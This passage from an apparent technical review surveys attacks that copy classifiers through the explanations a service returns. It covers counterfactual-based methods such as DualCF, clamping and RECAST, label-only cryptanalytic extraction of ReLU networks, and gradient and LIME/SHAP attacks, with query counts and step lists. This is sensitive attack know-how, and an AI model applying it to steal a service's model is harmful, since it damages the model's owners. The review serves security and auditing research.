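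On the five datasets described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that DualCF produced high-fidelity surrogates with fewer queries than earlier strategies. Since every attack had the same query budget, the comparison already accounts for DualCF's second query. A few well-placed pairs were more useful than a larger set of examples at uneven distances from the boundary.

As in the linear case, DualCF needs a two-sided service because c is an approved input. On a one-sided service, the attacker can replace the second counterfactual with the halving search described earlier. In the example, five label queries place the boundary between 0.581 and 0.601, so the midpoint is within 0.01 of the true boundary. But each pair takes six queries instead of two.

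### Clamping: a different loss for counterfactuals

The Counterfactual Clamping Attack, which Dissanayake and Dutta proposed in 2024, corrects the shift by changing how the surrogate learns from the existing counterfactuals. It doesn't need a second point.

Let p be the score between 0 and 1 that the surrogate gives an example, with scores of 0.5 or more leading to approval. For an ordinary input, let y be 1 if the target approved it and 0 if the target rejected it. The loss is the usual one:

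−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For a counterfactual, the loss depends on a threshold k, usually 0.5:

- if p is above k, the loss is 0
- if p is k or less, the loss is −k log p − (1 − k) log(1 − p) − H(k)

The first two terms are the usual loss with k in place of y, so they are smallest when the surrogate's score is k. Their value there is H(k) = −k log k − (1 − k) log(1 − k). Subtracting H(k) makes the loss zero at the threshold, so it has no jump there.

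The table compares this with the loss for a counterfactual that the attacker has simply labelled "approved", using natural logarithms and k = 0.5.

| Surrogate's score for the counterfactual | Loss with the label "approved" | Clamped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

With the ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the surrogate's score for the counterfactual rises towards 1, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from the counterfactual. Clamping stops this once the surrogate approves the counterfactual. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's approval threshold, because k applies to the surrogate's score.

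Suppose the attacker in the one-feature example also has an approved input at 1. Ordinary training still puts the boundary at 0.31, halfway between 0 and 0.62. With clamping, the inputs at 0 and 1 put the boundary at 0.50. The surrogate already approves 0.62, so the counterfactual doesn't move the boundary any further.

An error of 0.10 remains because clamping stops the surrogate's boundary from moving above the counterfactual but doesn't pull it up to the counterfactual. In this example, the result is the same as if the attacker had ignored the counterfactual. Clamping helps when the ordinary examples alone would lead the surrogate to reject inputs that the target approves.

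Requiring a score of exactly 0.5 at the counterfactual would put the boundary at 0.62, which is much better here. It would also fit the earlier theorem's assumption that the two models' outputs match at the counterfactuals. But it would work badly with a generator that overshoots. If the service had returned 0.9, the surrogate's boundary would be at 0.9 and it would wrongly reject 30% of the input space, while a clamped surrogate would keep its boundary at 0.50.

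Dissanayake and Dutta tested clamping in the 400-query experiment described earlier. The table gives average fidelity on test data, with the reported spread between runs in percentage points.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals as ordinary examples | Clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% ± 3.2 | 94% ± 3.2 |
| COMPAS | 92% ± 3.2 | 96% ± 2.0 |
| Default Credit | 89% ± 8.9 | 99% ± 0.9 |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 91% ± 4.7 | 96% ± 2.2 |

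Clamping removed about a third of the disagreement on Adult Income, half on COMPAS and over 90% on Default Credit. The large reduction on Default Credit fits the earlier suggestion that many customers lie near the target model's boundary.

On Default Credit, clamping also made a poor surrogate much less likely. On Adult Income, the average gain was no larger than the spread between runs, so a single clamped surrogate could easily be worse than an ordinary one.

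### RECAST: counterfactuals as partial members of both classes

Clamping still trains a neural network, which can overfit when there are few examples. Zhao and colleagues designed RECAST, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, for an attacker or auditor with a small, fixed collection of decisions and one-sided counterfactuals. Many boundaries can fit such a collection, so RECAST aims to reproduce the target's decisions on typical inputs rather than locate the boundary.

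RECAST summarises each class by a prototype, which is a cloud of points. The prototype for the rejected class is a weighted average of two other clouds, the rejected inputs and the counterfactuals. The prototype for the approved class is a weighted average of the approved inputs and the same counterfactuals, so each counterfactual counts partly towards both classes.

Averaging clouds requires a way to measure the distance between them. If each cloud is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. RECAST uses the squared version, in which moving a point twice as far takes four times the effort. The average of two clouds under this distance is called a Wasserstein barycentre, and it lies part of the way along the path of least effort from one cloud to the other.

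For a given class, let A be the squared Wasserstein distance from the counterfactuals to the inputs of that class, and B the squared distance from the counterfactuals to the inputs of the other class. The counterfactuals' weight in the prototype is

λ = B / (A + 2B)

and the class's own inputs have weight 1 − λ. If the counterfactuals are equally far from both classes, λ is one third for each. If they lie closer to the approved inputs, they get more weight in the approved prototype and less in the rejected one. The weight can never exceed one half, so the class's own inputs always count at least as much as the counterfactuals.

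In the extreme case, the counterfactuals have the same distribution as the approved inputs. The formula then gives a weight of ½ for the approved class and 0 for the rejected class, so the counterfactuals change neither prototype. The paper gives these weights as 0 and 1, which must be a mistake, because a weight of 1 would turn the rejected prototype into a copy of the approved inputs.

Zhao and colleagues represent each prototype by 50 points, which start as a random sample of the class. An optimiser moves them to minimise the weighted sum of the two squared distances. RECAST then assigns a new input to the class whose prototype is nearer.

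This rule always produces a flat boundary. The squared Wasserstein distance from a single input x to a prototype is the average squared distance from x to the prototype's points, which equals

‖x − m‖² + v

where m is the centre of the prototype and v is the average squared distance of its points from that centre. Setting the distances to the rejected prototype (m₀, v₀) and the approved prototype (m₁, v₁) equal gives

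2(m₁ − m₀)·x = ‖m₁‖² − ‖m₀‖² + v₁ − v₀

This equation has the form a·x = b, so RECAST is a linear classifier in the features it uses. A surrogate this simple is unlikely to overfit a few hundred examples, but it can't match a curved boundary no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

The one-feature example is too small to show RECAST at its best. With one point each at 0, 0.62 and 1, the weights are 0.21 for the rejected class and 0.42 for the approved class. The prototypes lie at 0.13 and 0.84, and the boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.49. This boundary avoids most of the shift that ordinary training causes, but the attacker would have done slightly better without the counterfactual.

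### How well RECAST copies different targets

Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods that work with one-sided counterfactuals, using 100 rejected inputs, 100 approved inputs and a counterfactual for each rejected one. The targets were neural networks, logistic regressions and decision trees. The earlier experiments didn't include the California Housing dataset, where the task is to predict whether house values in a district are above the median. The table gives average fidelity over ten repetitions.

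| Dataset | Target | Ordinary examples | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Neural network | 80.1% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| | Logistic regression | 90.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| | Decision tree | 81.9% | 82.7% | 89.4% |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 41.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| | Logistic regression | 54.3% | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| | Decision tree | 39.6% | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Home-equity credit | Neural network | 42.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
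| | Logistic regression | 55.1% | 67.0% | 79.8% |
| | Decision tree | 62.0% | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| California Housing | Neural network | 45.9% | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| | Logistic regression | 47.7% | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| | Decision tree | 55.4% | 61.9% | 77.4% |

RECAST had the highest average in every row except one, where clamping was slightly ahead. On the decision trees, RECAST also beat the Tree Reconstruction Attack, whose fidelity ranged from 65% to 84%, though that attack was at a disadvantage because it had to work with fixed data.

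The figures for ordinary training are suspiciously low. On COMPAS, Aïvodji and colleagues reported 88% with 100 queries, and Dissanayake and Dutta reported 92% with 400. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to preprocessing. In their experiments, the attacker doesn't know how the target scales and encodes its features and has to choose its own method, which is more realistic than the usual assumption that both use the same one.

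Preprocessing probably isn't the whole explanation. For the logistic regression on California Housing, fidelity under ordinary training varied by only 0.1 percentage points between repetitions, although each used a different random sample. A surrogate that gave every district the same decision would produce this result, with fidelity near 50% and almost no variation. Some of the ordinary surrogates therefore probably approved nearly every district. This could be an extreme boundary shift or failed training. In either case, the comparison with clamping is more informative.

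RECAST loses some fidelity on logistic regression because it assumes so little. Its fidelity was between 79% and 91%, whereas the exact attacks on linear models can copy such targets perfectly when their stricter assumptions hold.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of RECAST to see which mattered, using the neural network on Adult Income. Fidelity fell from 90.8% to 81.6% without counterfactuals, and to 88.7% with counterfactuals but a fixed weight of one third for both classes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including the counterfactuals as partial members of both classes, and the formula for λ adds about two points.

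RECAST did considerably worse with an unbalanced sample. When 160 of the 200 inputs were rejected, its fidelity for the neural networks fell to 82% on Adult Income, 74% on COMPAS and 59% on home-equity credit. Clamping and ordinary training also lost fidelity, and RECAST still had higher fidelity than both on these three datasets.

Zhao and colleagues varied the query budget from 25 to 400 inputs per class and found that RECAST's advantage was clearest with the smallest budgets. In a separate test on Adult Income, they compared RECAST with a decision tree trained on decisions alone. The tree caught up at about 1,000 inputs per class and then overtook RECAST. They attribute the crossover to a trade-off between efficient use of data and the surrogate's flexibility, as one would expect from a surrogate with a flat boundary.

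In the noise experiments on census data mentioned earlier, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 on the scaled features. Fidelity fell for all three methods as the noise increased, but it fell less for RECAST than for the other two, which dropped sharply even at moderate levels. This suggests that RECAST handles unusual applicants better. It doesn't show how well RECAST would work with a service that returns noisy answers, because the data used to build the surrogates had no added noise.

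A more natural test used a logistic regression trained on 2018 income data from California and measured fidelity on people in Michigan in 2014. With a query size of 100, RECAST reached 86.6%, ordinary training 86.4% and clamping 64%. With a query size of 150, the figures were 88.9%, 86.0% and 63%, so RECAST had a real advantage over ordinary training only at the larger query size.

RECAST did less well on images and text than on tabular data. On images of two handwritten digits, with the nearest image of the other digit as the counterfactual, its fidelity was typically around 70% or slightly higher, which is weak for a task that is easy for most classifiers. On a classifier of toxic comments, fidelity levelled off at around 80%, using counterfactuals that a language model wrote by making small changes to the text.

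*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler precursor to RECAST. The method gives the counterfactuals the same fixed weight in both prototypes and adds a penalty to keep them equally far from the two prototypes. That penalty makes sense if the counterfactuals lie on the boundary, but not if they overshoot it, and RECAST drops it. The precursor's reported fidelity was between 93% and 97% with logistic regression targets and 300 to 500 queries.

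The precursor's comparison with other methods deserves little weight. Its results for ordinary training with 500 queries, including the spreads, are identical to those Dissanayake and Dutta reported for 400 queries and neural network targets. On all four datasets, the average fidelity of both rival methods then falls by exactly two points for every 100 fewer queries. Separate experiments would almost never produce such a regular pattern.

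### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what the service must return and in whether the attacker needs live access, meaning the ability to send new queries after seeing earlier answers.

| Method | Counterfactuals needed | Live access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualCF | Two-sided | Yes, for the second query | Fails on one-sided services; two queries per pair |
| Clamping | One-sided | No | Can overfit small samples; learns little from counterfactuals that overshoot |
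| RECAST | One-sided | No | Flat boundary; loses its advantage as data accumulate |

Clamping's loss function doesn't require live access to the model. Zhao and colleagues list the method as needing it, but they ran clamping on fixed data themselves. An attacker can therefore use either clamping or RECAST on explanations that rejected applicants have pooled, as long as the collection also includes some approved applicants. DualCF doesn't work on such a collection, because someone has to submit the suggested changes as new applications.

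DualCF is the most direct correction for an attacker with live access to a two-sided service, because it supplies the missing examples on the other side of the boundary. On a one-sided service, the choice depends mainly on the amount of data. RECAST did better in most tests with 100 inputs per class, while clamping reached between 94% and 99% with 400 queries in Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments. These results aren't directly comparable because the targets and preprocessing differed. But a neural network trained with clamping can keep improving with more queries, whereas RECAST is limited to the best flat approximation of a curved boundary.

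## Which conditions make reconstruction easier or harder

### Knowledge of the data

The inputs an attacker submits can matter more than their number. Aïvodji and colleagues ran their attack on Adult Income at the three levels of data knowledge described earlier. The first attacker has real records, the second knows only each feature's own distribution, and the third has neither. The table gives fidelity on real test records, averaged over the paper's four variants.

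| What the attacker knows | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 89.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Each feature's own distribution | 86.3% | 89.7% | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 82.0% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

An attacker who knew which values occur together needed about half as many queries as one who knew only the distribution of each feature. The first achieved with 250 queries what took the second 500, and with 500 what took the second 1,000. Since published statistics often include the distributions of single features, keeping the training records secret gives the model's owner little protection against this attack.

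The third attacker learned very little from 100 queries. A surrogate that always predicts a low income would agree with this target about 81% of the time, less than one point below the result in the table. Most uniform queries describe people who don't exist, so their counterfactuals tend to mark parts of the boundary that few real people are near. The apparent levelling off after 500 queries is less certain, because fidelity and accuracy are identical at 500 and 1,000 queries in two of the four variants, which looks like the copying error suspected in the Default Credit results.

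The mix of approved and rejected inputs may also affect reconstruction, but the evidence is weak. Zhao and colleagues report lower fidelity for all three of their methods when only 20% of the inputs were rejected. But each of the 12 averages is an exact whole number of percentage points below the balanced result for neural networks. This regularity is as suspicious as the one in the results for RECAST's precursor.

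### Knowledge of the model

The attacker gains little from knowing a neural network's exact architecture. In the experiment with real records and 1,000 queries, an attacker who used the target's own architecture reached 94.5% on average, while one who tried five others and kept the best reached 94.8%. The difference could be due to the small advantage of picking the best of five.

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the surrogates in their DualCF attack by halving the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, increasing it by half, or adding another layer. Fidelity barely changed on any of the five datasets. But the differences in size were small, since the surrogates for the real datasets had hidden layers of only 20 and 10 neurons.

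Dissanayake and Dutta tested a wider range of model sizes, pairing three target sizes with three surrogate sizes. The table shows the fidelity of clamping on Adult Income with 100 queries, first on test data and then on uniform inputs.

| Surrogate's hidden layers | Target: 20, 10 | Target: 20, 10, 5 | Target: 20, 20, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | 89% / 81% | 84% / 84% | 95% / 88% |
| 20, 10, 5 | 88% / 78% | 82% / 82% | 94% / 88% |
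| 20, 20, 10, 5 | 86% / 75% | 81% / 81% | 92% / 86% |

The smallest surrogate did at least as well as the others in every column, even when it copied the largest target. With 200 queries, the choice of surrogate changed fidelity on test data by at most two points. The choice can matter more in regions with little data. On COMPAS with 100 queries, the smallest surrogate of the three-layer target reached 95% fidelity on uniform inputs, while the largest reached 85%.

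The choice of target made a bigger difference, and the largest target model was the easiest to copy. The same was true on the home-equity credit data (HELOC), where fidelity on test data was 98% or 99% for the largest target and 89% to 94% for the other two. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to copy. The deepest network may have been easier to copy because applying the same penalty to every layer's weights gave it a simpler decision boundary.

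Knowing the target's model type is more useful than knowing its settings. When Khouna and colleagues copied decision trees and random forests, neural network surrogates always did worse than surrogates of the target's own type, whose boundaries also run parallel to the axes. Knowing settings such as the target's maximum depth didn't help and sometimes slowed the attack, probably because a depth limit restricts what the surrogate can learn.

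### How much the service returns

A two-sided service gives the attacker considerably more information. Dissanayake and Dutta compared four attacks that started from the same number of inputs. The last two also use the counterfactuals of the counterfactuals, so the query numbers understate how many requests they make. The table gives fidelity on test data for surrogates with the target's architecture.

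| Dataset and queries | One-sided, clamping | Two-sided, ordinary training | Two-sided, DualCFX | Two-sided, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit, 100 | 94% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Default Credit, 200 | 98% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| HELOC, 100 | 90% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| HELOC, 200 | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

On HELOC, ordinary training with two-sided counterfactuals beat clamping with one-sided ones, so having counterfactuals from both sides helped more than using the better loss function. Clamping with all the two-sided data cut the disagreement from 10% to 2% at 100 queries, although part of this gain comes from the extra requests.

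Services can also return several counterfactuals per query. Aïvodji and colleagues tried three, five and seven on Adult Income and found that fidelity rose with the number. At seven per query, 100 queries yield 700 counterfactuals, but these are probably less informative than counterfactuals for 700 different people, because each group of seven starts from the same input. The attacker also did slightly better with budgets of up to 500 queries when the generator drew on the training data.

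A separate test used 1,000 queries with five counterfactuals each, and varied DiCE's weight for proximity from 0.5 to 3 and its weight for diversity from 1 to 3. Higher weights tended to produce better copies. Diversity spreads the counterfactuals over more of the boundary. Raising either weight also reduces the relative influence of the term that pushes counterfactuals towards the desired class, which may leave them nearer the boundary. Applicants would also welcome varied suggestions that require little change, so these settings help both applicants and attackers.

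### Counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary

An attacker learns less about where the boundary is from a counterfactual well past it than from one close to it. Suppose a model with one feature rejects an input at 0.2 and has its boundary at 0.5. A counterfactual at 0.8 shows only that the boundary is between 0.2 and 0.8. One at 0.5 halves that range, and an attacker who knows it is the closest counterfactual can locate the boundary exactly.

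Dissanayake and Dutta measured the effect on HELOC with one-sided counterfactuals from six generators. Two search for the closest counterfactual, one using straight-line distance and the other the sum of absolute changes. The third, DiCE, had to leave four of the ten features unchanged. The fourth returns the nearest approved record. ROAR is designed to produce counterfactuals that stay valid if the model's weights change slightly. C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them, to find counterfactuals that resemble real data. The table gives fidelity with 200 queries.

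| Generator | Test data, ordinary training | Test data, clamping | Uniform inputs, ordinary training | Uniform inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, straight-line | 93% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Closest, absolute changes | 94% | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| DiCE, four features frozen | 95% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Nearest approved record | 94% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| ROAR | 93% | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| C-CHVAE | 78% | 82% | 85% | 78% |

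Histograms of the target model's scores show that counterfactuals that minimised straight-line distance scored close to 0.5, while those from the other generators often scored far above it. Most of this overshooting barely hurt the attacker's results on test data. Overshooting counterfactuals are more typical of the approved class, so treating them as ordinary examples shifts the boundary less. This may offset the less precise information they give about the boundary, which would explain why ordinary training did best with DiCE and why clamping added nothing in that case.

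C-CHVAE is the exception. When the attacker went from 100 to 200 queries, clamping's fidelity on uniform inputs fell from 89% to 78%. Overshooting alone can't explain the drop, because the nearest approved records also overshoot. The autoencoder's counterfactuals may be concentrated in a small part of the approved region, in which case more of them would reinforce a biased picture of that region.

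Frozen features contribute to overshooting, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but only when the other features must change in large steps. If another feature can vary continuously, the generator can change that one until it reaches the boundary. Suppose a lender requires ten points and gives one point per year of credit history and four for owning a home. An applicant with nine points needs one more year of history. If the service freezes credit history, the only remaining suggestion is to buy a home, which brings the total to 13.

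A service can also overshoot deliberately by requiring a minimum probability for the new decision. Wang and colleagues varied this threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and found only slight differences in DualCF's fidelity. They explain that training pushes a neural network to be confident about nearly every example, so its probability rises steeply at the boundary. If the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at a constant rate s along the path, a counterfactual with probability p lies at a distance of

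ln(p/(1 − p)) / s

from the boundary. For s = 50, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the counterfactual from 0.008 to 0.044 past the boundary. For s = 5, it moves from 0.08 to 0.44, which is a large part of a feature's range if the feature runs from 0 to 1. DualCF also cancels overshoots of equal size on the two sides, so a high threshold could hinder a one-sided attack more than this test suggests.

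### The match between generator and attack

The results on HELOC don't fully hold on other data. Zhao and colleagues compared similar generators on Adult Income, with a neural network as the target and a query size of 100.

| Generator | Ordinary training | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for small changes | 79.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| DiCE | 93.3% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| ROAR | 73.5% | 73.5% | 91.0% |
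| Nearest approved record | 71.2% | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| C-CHVAE | 35.7% | 81.7% | 92.3% |

Here ROAR was the worst generator for clamping, and using the nearest approved record hurt ordinary training badly. Small differences in the table mean little, since clamping scored 84.3% here but 89.3% in the paper's main results, for what appears to be the same setting. The larger differences depend mainly on how the attack uses the counterfactuals. With C-CHVAE, ordinary training produced a surrogate that agreed with the target less than half the time, while RECAST reached 92% agreement. The answers therefore contained enough information for a good copy, but ordinary training failed to use it.

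This helps explain why Khouna and colleagues usually got better copies by training tree surrogates on counterfactuals from DiCE than on those from the exact solver of Parmentier and Vidal. The comparison used the same number of queries, and the result held for both the ordinary attack and DualCF. It seems to contradict their exact attack on decision trees, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which relies on the solver's guarantees to prove that its copy is perfect.

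The Tree Reconstruction Attack takes a threshold directly from each exact counterfactual and uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists. Ordinary training loses that fact because labels on training examples can't express it. Training a tree surrogate treats each counterfactual and its query as just two labelled examples and typically puts the split halfway between them, so the surrogate suffers from boundary shift like any other.

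Without that information, the variety of the examples matters more. Khouna and colleagues suggest that DiCE's counterfactuals help because they are more diverse and don't all lie next to a boundary. Exact counterfactuals, by contrast, sit at the edges of the target's boxes, and many queries can lead to the same edge. The other two studies' results are consistent with this, since ordinary training did best with DiCE on both HELOC and Adult Income.

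DiCE's advantage may not last as the number of queries grows. On COMPAS, the exact counterfactuals did as well as DiCE's or slightly better after enough queries. When Khouna and colleagues used DualCF on random forests with 3,000 queries, average fidelity on test data was 98% or 99% with DiCE and rounded to 100% with the exact solver.

### Smoothness of the target

Dissanayake and Dutta also tested whether models whose output changes slowly are easier to copy, as their bound for trained surrogates suggests. They trained targets with the same architecture but different penalties on large weights. A stronger penalty generally gives a smaller Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. They estimated this constant by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these factors together. The surrogates' architecture and penalty stayed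 the same. For a given number of queries, fidelity tended to be lower for targets with larger constants.

A more likely explanation than steepness by itself is that the stronger penalty also gave the targets simpler boundaries. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but a model can become steeper without becoming harder to copy. Multiplying the final layer's weights and threshold by ten makes the score much steeper at the boundary but doesn't change any decisions or the closest counterfactuals, so an attacker who receives those counterfactuals faces the same problem. One counterfactual can also be enough to copy a linear model, however steep it is. Smaller Lipschitz constants usually go with better generalisation, so an owner who regularises a model to make it more reliable may also make it easier to copy.

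### How far the results transfer

Nearly all these measurements come from small public tables. Boston Housing has 506 records, and most of the target networks had two to four hidden layers with a few dozen neurons in total. The researchers often simplified the data further. For HELOC, both Wang and colleagues and Dissanayake and Dutta kept only ten of the 23 features. In Give Me Some Credit, only 10,026 of 150,000 borrowers are labelled "bad", but Wang and colleagues balanced the data by keeping equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. On the original mix, a surrogate that predicted "good" for every borrower would agree with most decisions, so the same fidelity would be less impressive.

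In all five studies, the researchers trained the targets and ran the generators themselves instead of attacking a company's live service. The attacker's real records usually came from the same dataset as the training data, whereas an outsider might have older records or data from another region. An outsider also might not know the target's preprocessing, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. None of the studies attacked a model that classifies graphs, such as networks of transactions.

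The tests on images and text by Zhao and colleagues are exploratory and cover only RECAST. RECAST's fidelity on handwritten digits was modest, but this doesn't show that image classifiers are hard to copy in general. Another attack or generator might do much better, because the samples contained only about 100 to 500 images of 784 pixels each, and the nearest image of the other digit may lie far from the boundary.

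In the test on toxic comments, a fixed language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, which the target then classified. The attacker used the same language model, which an outsider might not be able to identify. Zhao and colleagues reduced each comment to 50 numbers and attribute the limit on fidelity to the lost detail. Collecting more explanations would not remove such a limit.

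## What counterfactuals add to plain decisions, and how other explanations compare

A service that explains its decisions also reveals the decisions themselves, and an attacker can learn a good deal from those alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leak that an explanation causes as a difference between two attacks:

marginal leakage = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

M measures the attack's success, for instance as the surrogate's fidelity. The attacker sees the model's output o and the explanation e, has prior knowledge K and can make Q queries. The two terms differ only in e. Researchers can also hold fidelity fixed and count the queries that the explanation saves.

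Many studies do not isolate this difference because they introduce explanations together with a new way of choosing queries or training the surrogate. In the review's clearest example, an attack that identifies training records, a version without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin, so the explanations accounted for only part of the improvement. The weak baseline used by Aïvodji and colleagues also makes the contribution of explanations hard to isolate. A cleaner experiment in the review compared surrogates of image classifiers trained with and without feature-importance maps, keeping the rest of the design the same. The maps added at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on two easy datasets, but up to 9.3 and 7.5 points on two harder ones.

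Query counts can also mislead, because a service may run its model hundreds of times to produce an explanation that counts as one query. The attacker therefore needs fewer queries partly because the service does some of the computation for them.

Even a perfectly matched comparison can overstate how much explanations leak, because an attack designed around them may fail without them even though a different attack would have succeeded. Deciding whether an explanation is dangerous therefore requires knowing how well the best attack without it would do.

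### Finding the boundary from decisions alone

An attacker who has one approved and one rejected input can find a boundary point by binary search, which halves the segment between the two inputs with each label query. Ten queries shrink the segment to 1/1,024 of its original length.

Reconstructing a linear model with 20 features from labels alone takes about 200 queries, because the attacker needs 20 independent boundary points and finds each one with a ten-query search. If counterfactuals are chosen by straight-line distance, one is enough to reconstruct the model. Under the L1 norm, the attacker needs about 20, so each counterfactual saves only one search.

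The copy made from labels is only approximate, but ten more queries per point locate each point about 1,000 times as precisely. The points should also be far apart, because the same error tilts the copied boundary more when they are close together.

No method that uses only labels can do much better than 200 queries at this level of precision. The boundary has 20 free numbers (20 weights and a threshold, minus one because the overall scale doesn't matter). Fixing each to one part in 1,024 takes ten bits, so fixing all 20 takes 200 bits, and a yes-no decision supplies at most one. A single counterfactual can be enough because it contains 20 numbers with many digits each.

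Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that the number of queries needed for label-only extraction grows slowly with precision. According to Otto and colleagues, recovering a linear model's weights to within a relative error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) label queries, plus a term for how widely the weights can vary in size. This formula doesn't include the number of features, so it must give the number of queries per weight, since otherwise it would contradict the counting argument above.

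Counterfactuals reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct a linear model, but that number is already small without them. If a service allows each customer a few hundred queries, a customer can reconstruct a 20-feature linear model from the decisions alone.

### Neural networks from labels alone

A neural network's weights can also be extracted from labels, but this takes far more queries. The methods come from cryptographers, who treat the weights like a secret key. These methods use the bends in a ReLU network's decision boundary, where two flat pieces meet because a neuron switches on or off.

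Carlini and colleagues published a method at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025 that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. But in their tests on trained networks, one step used information from inside the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a neuron can block the attack if it is almost always active, and that observing it in its inactive state becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering such a neuron's weights from the next layer instead.

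The same researchers then carried out the whole attack on trained networks from labels alone, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The attack works as follows:

1. Find many places where the decision boundary bends, and measure the direction of the flat piece on each side.
2. Group the bends that the same neuron causes, and calculate that neuron's weights from them. This leaves open whether all the signs should be reversed.
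3. Settle the signs by comparing the weights with the directions of the flat pieces. Across many bends, the similarity varies more on the side where the neuron is active.
4. Move on to the next layer.

The targets classified small images of digits or clothing. They had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. On 100,000 random inputs, the copies agreed with the targets between 98.5% and 100% of the time. These inputs were noise, so the figures don't directly show how often the copies agree with the targets on real images.

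Reconstructing each four-layer network took about 5 billion queries, and each six-layer network took about 106 billion. Nearly all of these queries went into finding bends, at roughly 265,000 per bend. The attacker also had to know the architecture and be able to submit any input.

Exact counterfactuals could remove much of this work. With only labels, an attacker needs about as many boundary points as the network has inputs, here 784, to measure the direction of one flat piece of the boundary, and each point takes a binary search. A single counterfactual under straight-line distance gives that direction if it lies inside the piece.

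Two 2026 papers by other researchers also improve the label-only attack. *Normal Alignment* gives another way to recover the signs in polynomial time. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* speeds up the grouping of bends and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images. The reported speed-up of several orders of magnitude comes from less computation in the grouping step, so the attack still needs billions of queries.

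These numbers are for recovering the weights almost exactly. A copy that is right most of the time takes far fewer queries. The decision tree, for example, eventually matched RECAST using only labels. Counterfactuals therefore help most when the attacker can make only a few queries or wants a nearly exact copy.

### Gradients

Some services explain a decision with a gradient, the output's sensitivity to each feature. For a linear score a·x, the gradient is the list of weights a, so one query reveals all of them. For logistic regression, the attacker gets the weights by dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that input. This also gives the overall size of the weights, which closest counterfactuals don't reveal.

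Milli and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0)

The gradient of this function stays constant until a neuron switches on or off. The attacker uses binary search along a random line through the input space to find a point where the gradient changes. If only one neuron switches there, the gradients on either side differ by that neuron's contribution, wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign. After finding all h contributions, the attacker determines their signs by solving linear equations from 2h further outputs.

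With high probability, this recovers a functionally equivalent network from on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. The proof requires the lists of weights A₁, …, Aₕ to be linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden neurons than inputs. It also assumes that the neurons have no thresholds and that the service returns exact outputs and gradients.

Milli and colleagues tested a more general method on image classifiers. They trained surrogates to match the target's outputs, either alone or together with its gradients. Only the use of gradients varied, so the comparison comes close to measuring marginal leakage, although they reported the surrogates' accuracy instead of their fidelity. For a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, surrogates needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with gradients and 1,000 without them. For a similar network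 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed from 10,000 to 100.

Gradients gave a smaller advantage for larger networks. They reduced the number of queries about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, but helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, made practically no difference.

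Gradients save so many queries partly because each one contains so much information. For a digit image, a gradient has at least 784 numbers, one for each pixel. It describes how the model behaves at the queried input, which may be far from the decision boundary. A counterfactual has as many numbers as the input and shows where the boundary is.

### Feature importance

Many commercial platforms use explanations that rank features by importance. SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. LIME creates slightly altered versions of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. Unlike SHAP, LIME also gives ranges for numerical features, which it divides into bins. For example, its explanation might show that humidity between 88.5 and 95 was important.

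Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used LIME and SHAP explanations to choose queries. Their attack starts with one to five examples of each class. For each input, it creates new inputs by changing the features that the explanation ranks highest, usually three. With LIME it moves a feature just past the edge of its bin, and with SHAP by a fixed amount. It submits the new inputs to the target model, repeats the process and trains a surrogate on the outputs.

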